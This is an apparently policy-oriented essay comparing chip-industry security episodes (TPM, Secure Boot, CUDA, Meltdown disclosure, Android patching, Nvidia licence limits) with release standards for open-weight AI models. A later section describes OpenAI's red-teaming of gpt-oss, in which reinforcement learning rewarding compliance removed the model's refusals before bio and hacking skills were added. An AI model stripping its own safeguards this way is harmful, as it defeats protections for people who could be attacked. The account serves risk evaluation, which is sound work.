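In 1999 Intel, Microsoft, IBM, HP and Compaq formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a common security chip for PCs. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003, by which time AMD was also a leading member. The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), creates secret keys that never leave it unencrypted and keeps a record of the software the computer has loaded.

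The record works like a chain. As the computer starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it and sends this fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint)

A hash is a calculation whose result changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so malware that loads later cannot restore the value that a clean start would have produced. The TPM can "seal" a key, releasing it only when the register holds the expected value. If a virus has replaced part of the operating system, the value is wrong and the owner's encrypted files stay locked. The TPM can also sign the value and send it to someone else, the same kind of attestation that Nvidia's data-centre chips now provide.

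Anderson thought the project would take control away from computer owners. When people said that PC security was surely a good thing, he asked "security for whom?" A film company could refuse to send a film to any player that let customers copy it. Microsoft could seal documents so that only its own programs opened them. A law firm with sealed files from a thousand clients would then need each client's permission to switch to another word processor.

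Anderson thought Intel's motive was defensive. The company wanted the PC to become the centre of home entertainment, and film studios and record labels would not allow that unless PCs could prevent copying. The plan would have increased demand for Intel's chips by giving other companies power over Intel's customers. Anderson added that high membership fees made it hard for small businesses to join the group, and that charging for licences discriminated against free software.

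David Safford, who worked at IBM but was speaking for himself, had already answered an earlier version of these objections in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip only answers requests and cannot stop a program from running, that the owner could switch it off, and that the specification contained no list of approved software. He compared condemning the chip because it might help prevent copying to banning encryption because terrorists might use it.

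Safford was right about the chip as it existed. It protected people's keys from viruses, and IBM was already working on free Linux software for it. But Anderson was mainly worried about what companies would build on top of the chip, and a specification was little reassurance about that.

In *Trusted Computing* (2003), Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, took a position between the two. He thought the chip's security benefits were real and that many fears about it came from misconceptions. But he objected to attestation, which cannot distinguish a virus that changes a computer's software from an owner who changes it on purpose. At the time, someone whose bank required Microsoft's browser could set a different browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would make impossible.

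Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let only a computer's owner send an attestation that did not match the software running on it. The owner could still detect a virus, but a website could no longer force anyone to use a particular program. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea. Intel did write a policy on owners' choice and control. Schoen's *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003) praised its practices but concluded that the policy could not prevent abuse.

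### Which predictions came true

More than twenty years later, it is possible to check several of Anderson's predictions.

| What Anderson expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The security chip would move into the main processor | Largely true: Intel and AMD now build TPM functions into their processors or chipsets |
| Switching the system off might become intolerable by 2008 | Not by 2008, but Windows 11 has officially required a TPM since 2021 |
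| Sealed files would trap law firms in Microsoft Office | False: other programs still open most Office files |
| Young programmers would lose interest in free software | False: free software has grown enormously |
| Companies would refuse service to machines with unapproved software | Partly true: some banking apps reject modified phones, and some online games require a TPM |

The worst predictions for PCs did not come true. Most people who use a TPM today use it to encrypt their disks, which protects their files if someone steals the computer. The critics may still have been right to object, since public opposition may have been one reason Microsoft dropped most of its plans for a more restrictive system in the mid-2000s. The predictions came closest to coming true on phones and in games, where companies had a commercial reason to demand attestation and users had little power to refuse.

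Anderson's question also applies to open-weight models, but he wanted to protect owners from companies that treated them as adversaries. Someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model is an actual adversary, and usually controls the machine that runs it. A hardware control could stop the attack only by working against that person's wishes, which is what Anderson and Schoen feared, and it would be useless if it included Schoen's override.

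User security and third-party security therefore require opposite designs. A TPM controlled by its owner protects criminals as well as hospitals, and giving someone else control of the chip gives that party power over both. Safford said the TPM's designers trusted its owner, so they had not tried to make it resist the owner's physical attacks. Anyone who proposed hardware safeguards for open-weight models would have to give up that assumption and explain who should control the chip instead.

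### Secure Boot and Microsoft's keys

Secure Boot goes further than a TPM because it can stop software from starting. Intel created the first version of the firmware that now starts most PCs and handed its development to an industry group, the UEFI Forum. The group's specification requires the firmware to check a digital signature before it runs the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The firmware uses one list of keys and programs to accept and another, which takes priority, of those to reject.

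The specification leaves open whose keys belong on the first list, and Microsoft decided that for most PCs. Edge (2012), in *LSS*, reports a talk by Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who worked on the problem, explaining that PC makers had to include Microsoft's key and turn Secure Boot on by default to sell a machine as certified for Windows 8. They earned so little on each laptop that Microsoft's marketing payments made certification hard to refuse.

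At first Garrett feared that new PCs would not run Linux at all. In January 2012 Microsoft added a rule that owners of PCs with Intel-type processors must be able to switch Secure Boot off or install their own keys. Garrett explained on his mjg59 blog that they could even delete Microsoft's keys. On certified machines with ARM processors, Microsoft required manufacturers to prevent owners from switching Secure Boot off or installing their own keys.

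Linux distributions still needed a way to start on an ordinary PC without asking beginners to change its settings. They could have set up their own signing authority and asked PC makers to include its key, but Garrett estimated that this would cost at least millions of dollars and take more than a year, and nobody volunteered to do it. Instead, developers wrote a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs. The shim then checks the rest of Linux with the distribution's own key.

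This gave Microsoft some influence over how Linux works. If attackers could use a signed copy of Linux to start an infected copy of Windows, Microsoft might put the Linux bootloader on the rejected list. Linux developers therefore planned to block some features when Secure Boot was on, including one that replaces the running kernel without a restart. Garrett called the system "much less bad than it could be". He thought it would make Linux somewhat more secure but mainly benefit Windows.

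Dependence on Microsoft's keys caused a different problem in 2026. The certificate behind the shim's signature dated from 2011 and expired on 27 June. The Linux distribution Debian (2026) explains that people who run certificate systems usually begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which in this case would have been the end of 2018. Microsoft created the replacement in 2023 but did not start signing shims with it until October 2025, eight months before the old one expired.

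Another distribution, AlmaLinux (2026), confirmed that existing systems would start as before. But Microsoft can sign the next security repair to the shim only with the new certificate, and older PCs that have not received that certificate will not start the repaired version. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) quotes the developer of an update service, who found that about 99% of updates to the list of accepted keys succeeded. At that rate, the update would fail on 100,000 of every 10 million PCs. One manufacturer had lost the secret key that controls its machines' settings.

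Linux distributions had no say in any of this. They could complain or, as Debian did, prepare bootloaders with both signatures, but they could not make Microsoft start sooner.

Signing open-weight models is less risky at present because anyone can create a key and sign a model, and no chip refuses to load an unsigned one. The risk would grow if a widely used program or hosting platform began to trust only certain keys by default. A university that had fine-tuned a model might then need approval from a company that also publishes competing models. A signature format can be completely open, as the Secure Boot specification is, and still leave one company deciding whose signatures count. A standard for open-weight models should therefore specify who chooses the trusted keys, how to appeal against a rejection and when to replace old keys.

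### How CUDA became the default

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Before that, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip for other calculations often had to express them as graphics operations. CUDA let them write ordinary-looking programs in a version of C. It was free, but it ran only on Nvidia's chips.

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used CUDA and two gaming cards to train AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers copied their methods. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of the calculations that neural networks use most. The developers of popular AI tools built it into their software, so a student could depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code. By early 2025 Nvidia counted almost six million developers who used CUDA and its other software tools.

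Nvidia shaped software through CUDA without needing a standards committee. CUDA was early, worked well and came with good support, and each new program written for it gave the next programmer another reason to use it. Researchers got years of engineering for free, though Nvidia's customers would find it expensive to leave.

CUDA ties small customers to Nvidia much more tightly than large ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has 50 routines written for CUDA, and an engineer needs two weeks to rewrite and test each one for AMD's chips. That is 100 weeks of work, or about $400,000 for an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. To make the change worthwhile, AMD's chips would have to be 40% cheaper if the company spends $1 million on chips, but only 0.4% cheaper if it spends $100 million. Nvidia therefore has another reason to want many small customers.

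Competitors have responded by imitating CUDA. AMD provides tools that convert CUDA programs to run on its own chips. Users of PyTorch, the most popular tool for building models, still select an AMD chip by typing "cuda", because PyTorch's developers kept the name so that existing programs would work. Nvidia's licence limits this kind of compatibility by forbidding people to reverse engineer its tools' output in order to run it on other makers' chips.

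CUDA also gave Nvidia influence over technical habits unrelated to buying chips. In 2020 Nvidia introduced TF32, which speeds up calculations by keeping about three significant digits instead of seven. PyTorch switched it on by default for its main calculation on Nvidia's newer chips. The lower precision was fine for most neural networks but could make scientific results inaccurate, and many users did not know about the change. In 2022 PyTorch's maintainers switched TF32 off by default. They did not need Nvidia's permission, because PyTorch is open source and Nvidia does not control it.

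A flaw in widely used software can affect everyone who relies on it. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a serious flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs share a server's AI chips. A malicious program could escape its isolation and take over the server. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had the toolkit installed. Nvidia released a fix within weeks, but it was incomplete, and the company had to issue another in 2025. Because the toolkit came from a single supplier, one fix could repair many systems at once, but their owners had to wait for Nvidia to get it right.

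CUDA is the closest precedent among these cases for how Nvidia might come to set security practice for open-weight models. Developers may adopt NOOA or OpenShell because they are free and convenient, and other companies may then build security products on top of them. Nvidia's default settings would then become common practice, even if the alliance never finished a written standard. A hospital that later wanted to change chips might have to rebuild its security controls as well as its AI software.

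NOOA is open source, so competitors can adapt it more freely than they can adapt CUDA. This openness would help most if programmers outside Nvidia had the authority to change NOOA's defaults, as PyTorch's maintainers did with TF32.

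## When chip sales and software security conflicted

PyTorch's maintainers could switch TF32 off by default, but outsiders have less power over problems in a chip, its drivers or the drivers' licence, and the chip maker may lose sales by helping them. Outsiders were in this position when Intel learned of two serious flaws in its processors, when phone chip makers stopped supporting old products, and when Nvidia limited what people could do with its gaming cards.

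### How Meltdown and Spectre worked

Modern processors save time by acting on predictions. Suppose a program must check whether a user may read a record before fetching it. The processor predicts that the check will pass, fetches the record before the check finishes, and discards the result if the prediction was wrong. But the fetch has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Another program can detect the change by timing its own memory reads, and use it to infer data it isn't allowed to see.

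Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the operating system's kernel. Spectre could make correctly written programs leak their own data. On a cloud server, either flaw could expose one customer's data to another. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, said in an August 2018 talk that an attacker could read about 2,000 bytes a second. That is slow, but reading a 32-byte encryption key would take only a fraction of a second. The attacker first had to run a program on the machine, and could read memory but not change it.

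### Whom Intel told

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told Intel about both problems in June 2017. It usually gives a company 90 days before publishing, but it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018. According to SecurityWeek, the companies moved disclosure up to 3 January after outside experts noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw.

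The table combines two accounts of the months in between: a letter from Intel (2018) to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, a talk by the Linux maintainer Gleixner (2019).

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other Linux companies |
| October | The maintainers of Linux for Intel-type processors, about part of Meltdown |
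| 21 December | The same maintainers, about Spectre |
| 3 January 2018 | The public and the US government's computer emergency team |

Intel gave each Linux company its own contact team and did not let the companies talk to one another, so they wrote different fixes for the same problem. eWeek (2018) quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that maintainers "yelled at" Intel until it relented in the last week of December. By then, an outside researcher had spotted a fix for Meltdown that had been in a test version of Windows since November. A skilled attacker could have studied that fix before most Linux developers knew about the flaw.

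The maintainers learned of Spectre 13 days before its publication, a period that included Christmas. In January they had three competing sets of patches, and Gleixner says all three were broken. Another maintainer, Lutomirski (2018), wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that the independent developers told in good time could be counted on one hand. Intel gave no advance notice to Debian, a free Linux distribution built largely by volunteers. Kroah-Hartman said most of the world ran Debian or its own version of the kernel, and that one large cloud provider had found that fewer than 10% of its Linux machines ran commercially supported Linux.

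Intel told the committee that it had informed only companies that could help protect users, because each extra person made a leak more likely. It also said it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. These are good reasons to keep the list short. Intel also needs other companies to deliver its fixes, because it mainly sells components. But Intel chose the list by commercial relationship, which suited the problem badly because the people who wrote the kernel for most of the affected servers were among those best able to help.

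### What Congress objected to

The House committee had asked whether Intel considered how secrecy might affect healthcare and energy. Intel answered that the risk to most industrial control systems was probably low. It did not discuss the ordinary servers where hospitals keep patient records.

Senators discussed the matter at a hearing on 11 July 2018. MeriTalk (2018) reports that Intel declined to testify and that the committee's chairman, John Thune, said only IBM had told the US government before the flaws became public. Arm, which designs processors for other companies to make, said it had done so too. Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat, called the lack of notice "baffling and also inexcusable". Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws were disclosed early, before it had done so.

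Thune was also troubled that Huawei had known in advance. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) says Intel reportedly told Chinese customers before it told the U.S. government. Huawei made computers that needed the fixes, so excluding it would have left its customers exposed. Thune and Representative Greg Walden made the complaint that applies best to AI standards in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). They wrote that late notice increases the danger for companies that have to test patches extensively before installing them. Hospitals are a typical example, and chip makers rarely notify them early.

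### Slower computers and a ban on measuring them

The repairs worked partly by stopping processors from guessing, which slowed computers. Intel first reported slowdowns of 6% or less in tests on recent PCs, according to HotHardware's *Intel 8th Gen Core CPUs Show 10% Slowdown In JavaScript-Heavy Tasks*. Its later results for data centres ranged from no slowdown to 25%, according to PC Gamer's *Intel reveals 0-25 percent performance impact from Meltdown and Spectre patches*.

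Customers who ran their own tests sometimes found larger slowdowns. In *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) tested Intel servers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre with a large supercomputer. With all the fixes in place, the standard Linux kernel took about 15% longer to open network connections and 50% longer to write to a local disk. The team chose both tests to show the worst case. Two heavy computing jobs, one of which trained a small neural network, slowed by 21% and 16%. Nearly all of that loss came from an update to the processor's built-in code and remained when the team switched off the software fixes, so a closed laboratory that trusted all its users could not easily avoid it.

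If every job takes 20% longer, a data centre needs 20% more machines to finish the same work on time. A chip flaw whose fix slows it down can therefore bring the maker extra orders, unless customers switch to a competitor. Some could have switched to AMD, whose processors were not vulnerable to Meltdown, yet Intel's revenue rose 13% in 2018 to a record of about $71 billion. Strong demand from cloud companies explains much of that growth, so the figure shows only that Intel did not lose much business over the flaws, not that it profited from them.

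The clearest conflict came that August, when Intel released a repair for a related flaw called Foreshadow. Its licence banned anyone who installed the repair from publishing speed tests. According to The Register's *Intel rips up microcode security fix license that banned benchmarking* (2018), Debian withheld the repair from its users because of the licence. Full protection for virtual machines also meant turning off hyper-threading, which lets each processor core handle two tasks at once. Red Hat found that this usually reduced a machine's performance by up to 30%. Intel removed the ban within days of the first report. Bruce Perens, a veteran of the open-source movement who had led the protest, suspected that the ban came from a lawyer who did not know where the code was going. Even if he is right, a licence term that hid a product's weaknesses had kept a security repair from Debian's users.

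### How the process improved

Intel handled the disclosure of Foreshadow much better. Gleixner (2018) wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that Intel told maintainers reasonably early and let everyone involved talk to one another.

The maintainers then made the improvement permanent. Intel's lawyers had wanted a non-disclosure agreement, but Linux has no legal body that can sign one, so the maintainers wrote a memorandum of understanding instead. Under the process described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, a chip maker reports a flaw to a small team, which brings in whichever experts it needs. The company has five working days to object to an expert, after which the team treats silence as consent. Anyone who breaks confidence loses access to that case and future ones. Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm named people to help with the process.

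Intel's server sales depended on Linux, so it had good reason to cooperate. Fixing the flaws has been harder. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that fixes built into newer processors had cut the slowdown tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system, but had hardly reduced it for JavaScript, which most web pages use. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, considers flaws like Meltdown manageable and flaws like Spectre much harder to fix.

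### Phones that stopped getting repairs

Phone owners had much less influence over chip makers than Linux's maintainers did. A security fix for an Android phone normally passes through several companies.

1. Google repairs Android's shared code.
2. The chip maker, often Qualcomm or MediaTek, repairs its own drivers and adapts them to new versions of Android.
3. The phone maker adds both sets of repairs to its customised version of Android and tests the result.
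4. In some countries, the mobile network tests it again.
5. The owner installs it.

If the chip maker stops supporting a chip, the phone maker can pass on Google's fixes for a while but may be unable to fix the chip's closed software. The Dutch company Fairphone had this problem with its second phone, which went on sale in December 2015 with a 2014 Qualcomm chip. Google released Android 7 eight months later, and Qualcomm did not support it on that chip. Fairphone's engineers finished adapting Android 7 to the phone themselves in late 2018, and the company kept the phone updated until 2023. Long support was therefore possible, but few phone makers would have paid for it.

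A chip maker earns money when someone buys a phone and usually nothing more while they keep it. Someone who replaces a phone every two years buys twice as many chips as someone who waits four. Supporting an old chip takes engineers' time and may delay the next sale. Phone makers have much the same incentive.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated in 2015 that, on average, 87.7% of Android devices had at least one of 11 known critical vulnerabilities. The average device received 1.26 updates a year. The researchers mostly blamed phone makers. Google reported that about half of the devices in use at the end of 2016 had gone a year without a security update.

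Chip makers seem to have contributed to the problem. In 2018 the German company Security Research Labs checked phones for patches they were already supposed to have. Phones with MediaTek chips were missing 9.7 of them on average, compared with 1.1 for phones with Qualcomm chips. The gap is only partial evidence that chip makers contributed, because MediaTek's chips were common in cheap phones, whose makers may have skipped patches for other reasons.

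American regulators looked mainly at the phone makers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected information from eight of them, including Apple and Samsung, but not from Qualcomm or MediaTek, although an FTC official had named chipset makers among the parties that handle updates, according to eWeek. The FTC found in 2018 that support varied widely, even between phones with the same price or manufacturer. Inside Privacy notes that manufacturers tended to put their expensive and popular models first and that many kept no regular records of their decisions. Buyers could seldom find out how long support would last, so a company was unlikely to win customers by offering more of it. The FTC recommended changes but did not require any.

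### Why phones now get longer support

In 2017 Google made Android phones cheaper to support by putting a stable interface between the operating system and the chip maker's software, a change it called Project Treble. Phone makers could then install a new version of Android without waiting for new drivers. In 2019 Google also began sending fixes for some parts of Android directly to phones. By Google's own figures, Android 8 had reached 8.9% of devices just before Android 9 came out in 2018, while Android 9 had reached 22.6% just before Android 10 came out in 2019.

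Treble could not fix a security hole in an old driver, so phones still needed the chip maker for that. It also left chip makers with more combinations of old drivers and new Android versions to test. Google reduced that work in 2020, and Qualcomm promised four years of security updates for its new phone chips. In February 2025 Qualcomm extended this to eight years, starting with phones that used its latest top-end chip. Phone makers still decided whether to offer the updates.

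By then long support had become a selling point. Google had promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung matched the promise a few months later. The European Union added a legal duty in a product-design rule, separate from its wider product-security law. Since 20 June 2025, companies selling phones in the EU have had to offer free security updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Each update must be available within four months of the release of the underlying code. A phone on sale from 2025 to 2027 therefore needs updates until 2032. The rule applies to the phone's seller, who must find a chip that will be supported for that long. But it refers to updates that a manufacturer provides, so a company that provides none could argue that it has not broken the rule.

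The EU adopted its rule in 2023, so when Qualcomm promised eight years of support, it knew about the rule and knew that its biggest customers were competing on support. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the rule and the competition. In the earlier model of when a security measure pays, Google's redesign lowered the cost, competition raised the extra sales, and the rule increased the internalised share of the harm. Support got much better once all three had changed, about ten years after the Cambridge study.

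### When Nvidia restricted its own customers

Around the start of 2018, Nvidia changed the licence for the drivers of its GeForce and Titan gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres. The Register reported at the time that a top GeForce card cost $699, while Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, the V100, cost more than $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times faster at very precise calculations, but a technician at a medical research centre told The Register that much of the centre's work did not need that precision.

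Nvidia said it had never designed gaming cards to run day and night in crowded racks, and that it did not intend to stop researchers from using them on a small scale. Heat and wear were real problems, but the company made an exception for blockchain work, including cryptocurrency mining, which runs under the same conditions. Fortune (2018) suggested that Nvidia was happy to take short-term sales from miners but had a long-term reason to move AI customers to its expensive chips.

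At least one large customer obeyed the ban. TechPowerUp reports that the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet suspended new orders for servers with Titan cards in December 2017, after a notice from Nvidia. Big server makers also had a strong reason to obey, because they depended on Nvidia for chips. No public count shows how many smaller companies ignored the ban. Several rent out GeForce cards openly, perhaps with permission. Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 still bars GeForce cards from data centres and no longer makes an exception for blockchain.

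The same licence allows people to use the drivers only for lawful purposes, so anyone who attacks a hospital using a GeForce card is already breaking Nvidia's terms. To enforce them, Nvidia would have to find out about the misuse, which is much harder than noticing a server company's advertisement. The licence also limits Nvidia's total liability to five dollars as far as the law allows, and makes customers cover claims that arise from products they build with the drivers. A stranger who suffers an attack never agreed to those terms, but they show how a supplier can use a contract to pass the cost of harm to its customers.

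### The limit on mining

In February 2021 Nvidia restricted mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum on its new RTX 3060 gaming card. Miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia could recognise Ethereum mining from the calculation itself, and *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the card's drivers would detect it and cut its speed by about half. The company offered miners a separate range of cards with no display outputs.

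Nvidia hoped to win gamers' goodwill and gain a new product to sell. It was probably also concerned about the second-hand market, which miners had flooded with used gaming cards after an earlier boom collapsed in 2018. No gamer would want a used mining card, because it cannot drive a screen. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) gives sales of mining products as $150 million for the first quarter of 2021, less than 3% of the company's revenue. The mining cards were not very attractive to buyers. Based on figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, an RTX 3080 gaming card did about 60% more mining per unit of electricity than the best of them.

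The first mining limit lasted about three weeks before Nvidia accidentally undid it, which PCWorld described as the company cracking its own protection. In May, Nvidia extended a revised limit to three more models, but only to newly made cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). People who already owned one could keep mining at full speed. Thacker (2021) doubted that the change would make cards easier to buy. The revised limit held up better, but by May 2022 popular mining software could restore most cards to full speed. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need graphics chips, and miners' demand for the cards disappeared.

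Nvidia had twice restricted how paying customers could use its products, without asking them, when it saw a commercial advantage. Its 2025 argument against kill switches still holds, because neither restriction let anyone turn off someone else's chip. But the company cannot claim to object in principle to controlling how people use its products.

### Who was harmed and what helped them

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | What brought correction | Time taken |
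|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's late notice | Linux maintainers and users outside the chosen companies | Maintainers' protests, then questions from Congress | About seven months after disclosure |
| Intel's ban on speed tests | Debian users waiting for the repair | Public protest | Days |
| Short support for phones | Owners, especially of cheap phones | Google's redesign, competition and EU law | About ten years |
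| Nvidia's data-centre ban | Small companies and laboratories with tight budgets | Nothing so far | None |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Miners | They got around it, then Ethereum changed | 19 months |

Chip makers were quickest to help the people they depended on. Intel needed Linux's maintainers, who knew one another and complained together. Phone owners were scattered, and most did not know which company had made their chip. Hospitals attacked by criminals using open-weight models may not be customers of the compute supplier, so they would probably need a regulator or a large customer to pressure the supplier for them.

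### Why released weights are different

Intel could not recall its flawed processors, and many stayed in service for years. Software updates protected them because their owners wanted protection, but someone using an open-weight model to break into hospitals does not want a safer version.

Safeguards against misuse are more like the mining limit, because both work against the wishes of the machine's owner. Nvidia wrote the drivers and could strengthen the limit in its next batch of cards, but miners still got past it. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control over copies it has released.

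Intel's seven months of private notice, however badly it used them, gave engineers time to prepare repairs before attackers knew where to look. With an open-weight model, that preparation time has to come before the weights are public, as it did in Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

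## Standards led by model developers

Only the developer can arrange that preparation time, because nobody else has the weights before release. The developer also knows what went into the training data, still has the staff and software that trained the model, and alone decides whether to publish it. A chip designer has none of these advantages when another company trained the model. Developers therefore seem well suited to write a standard for releasing models, which Nvidia's alliance has not taken up, although they would be judging their own products and their competitors'.

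### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss show in unusual detail what a developer can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, came with figures for how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but an attacker would modify it first. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that a capable attacker could make.

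They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. The work had two stages.

1. **Removing the refusals.** The team used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the answers it is meant to encourage. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost zero without making it worse at difficult science questions.
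2. **Adding skill.** For biology, the team trained the model to search the web and to spot errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

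In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models, though often by a margin too small to mean much. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

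The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code in private, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights on 5 August 2025.

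The team compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with other open models as released, which probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added. But the team's training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its harness was simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of the model.

### What outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and an hour of questions and answers with the team. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

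Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. It also tried a harness in which the model proposes several actions and picks the best.

OpenAI declined to use that kind of harness in every test because it expected little further gain. This is the most important of the three urgent recommendations it turned down, since a better harness can raise a model's score and the exercise was meant to find the highest score an attacker could reach. OpenAI listed the recommendations it declined, with its reasons, so outsiders can at least dispute them. The reviewers improved the test but had no vote on the threshold or the release.

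Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method. Developers have since taken several kinds of precautions. OpenAI's next release, gpt-oss-safeguard, was a fine-tuned version of the same models that judges whether a text breaks a safety policy the user has written, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. Z.AI gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Neither step replaces measuring what a hostile user could turn the finished weights into.

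The reassuring result of 2025 is also weak evidence about today's best models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical", the level above High, for the first time. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They expected that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, but those methods are still weak.

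### What other developers have promised

Many developers have published frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. In December 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia but not Mistral or any Chinese developer. But Mistral and Z.AI had signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to set limits on severe risks and not to deploy models that exceed them. Alibaba and DeepSeek joined a Chinese industry pledge later that year.

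| Developer | What it has committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards (2025 framework) | It may relax this if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta | Not to release a model that gives significant help with a catastrophic attack until the risk is lower (2025 framework, since updated) | Meta judges whether the risk is low enough |
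| Google | To review a written safety argument before launching a model with critical abilities (2025 framework) | The review is internal |
| Mistral | To set risk limits and stay within them (2024 pledge) | Where the limits lie |
| Z.AI | The same pledge; its framework with Concordia AI adds red and yellow lines | Who answers for modified copies |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | To test models for serious dangers (2024 pledge) | What result would stop a release |

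Most of these commitments cover both open and closed models. Filters and account checks might count as "sufficient safeguards" on a closed model, but a developer cannot enforce them once people download the weights. A commitment about open weights is therefore strong only if the developer evaluates the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' nearest equivalent to Nvidia's alliance is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Three of the six also rent out computing time, so the Forum's members include compute suppliers. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, according to the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025).

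The Forum has worked on cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. It has also worked on biology, which the alliance has done little work on. In March 2025, more than a year before the alliance drafted SAFE, the Forum's members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's published reports are mainly guidance. In June 2025 it described the safeguards that members were using or studying and their known limits (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) applied this work to a single kind of risk for the first time. Such reports can help a developer write a better framework, but they do not oblige any member to hold a model back.

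### Closed-model developers and their open rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that customers could partly replace with free ones, so both companies gain if governments restrict open weights. In July 2026, The Information cited unnamed sources who said the two companies were quietly lobbying on a shared agenda. They wanted government reviews to cover models from competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. Some competitors replied that reviews should focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Both sides had good safety arguments for rules that would also help their own businesses.

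In public, both companies took softer positions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The company wanted a national framework but did not explain how it would work. A few days later, it signed the open letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which OpenAI and Google also depend.

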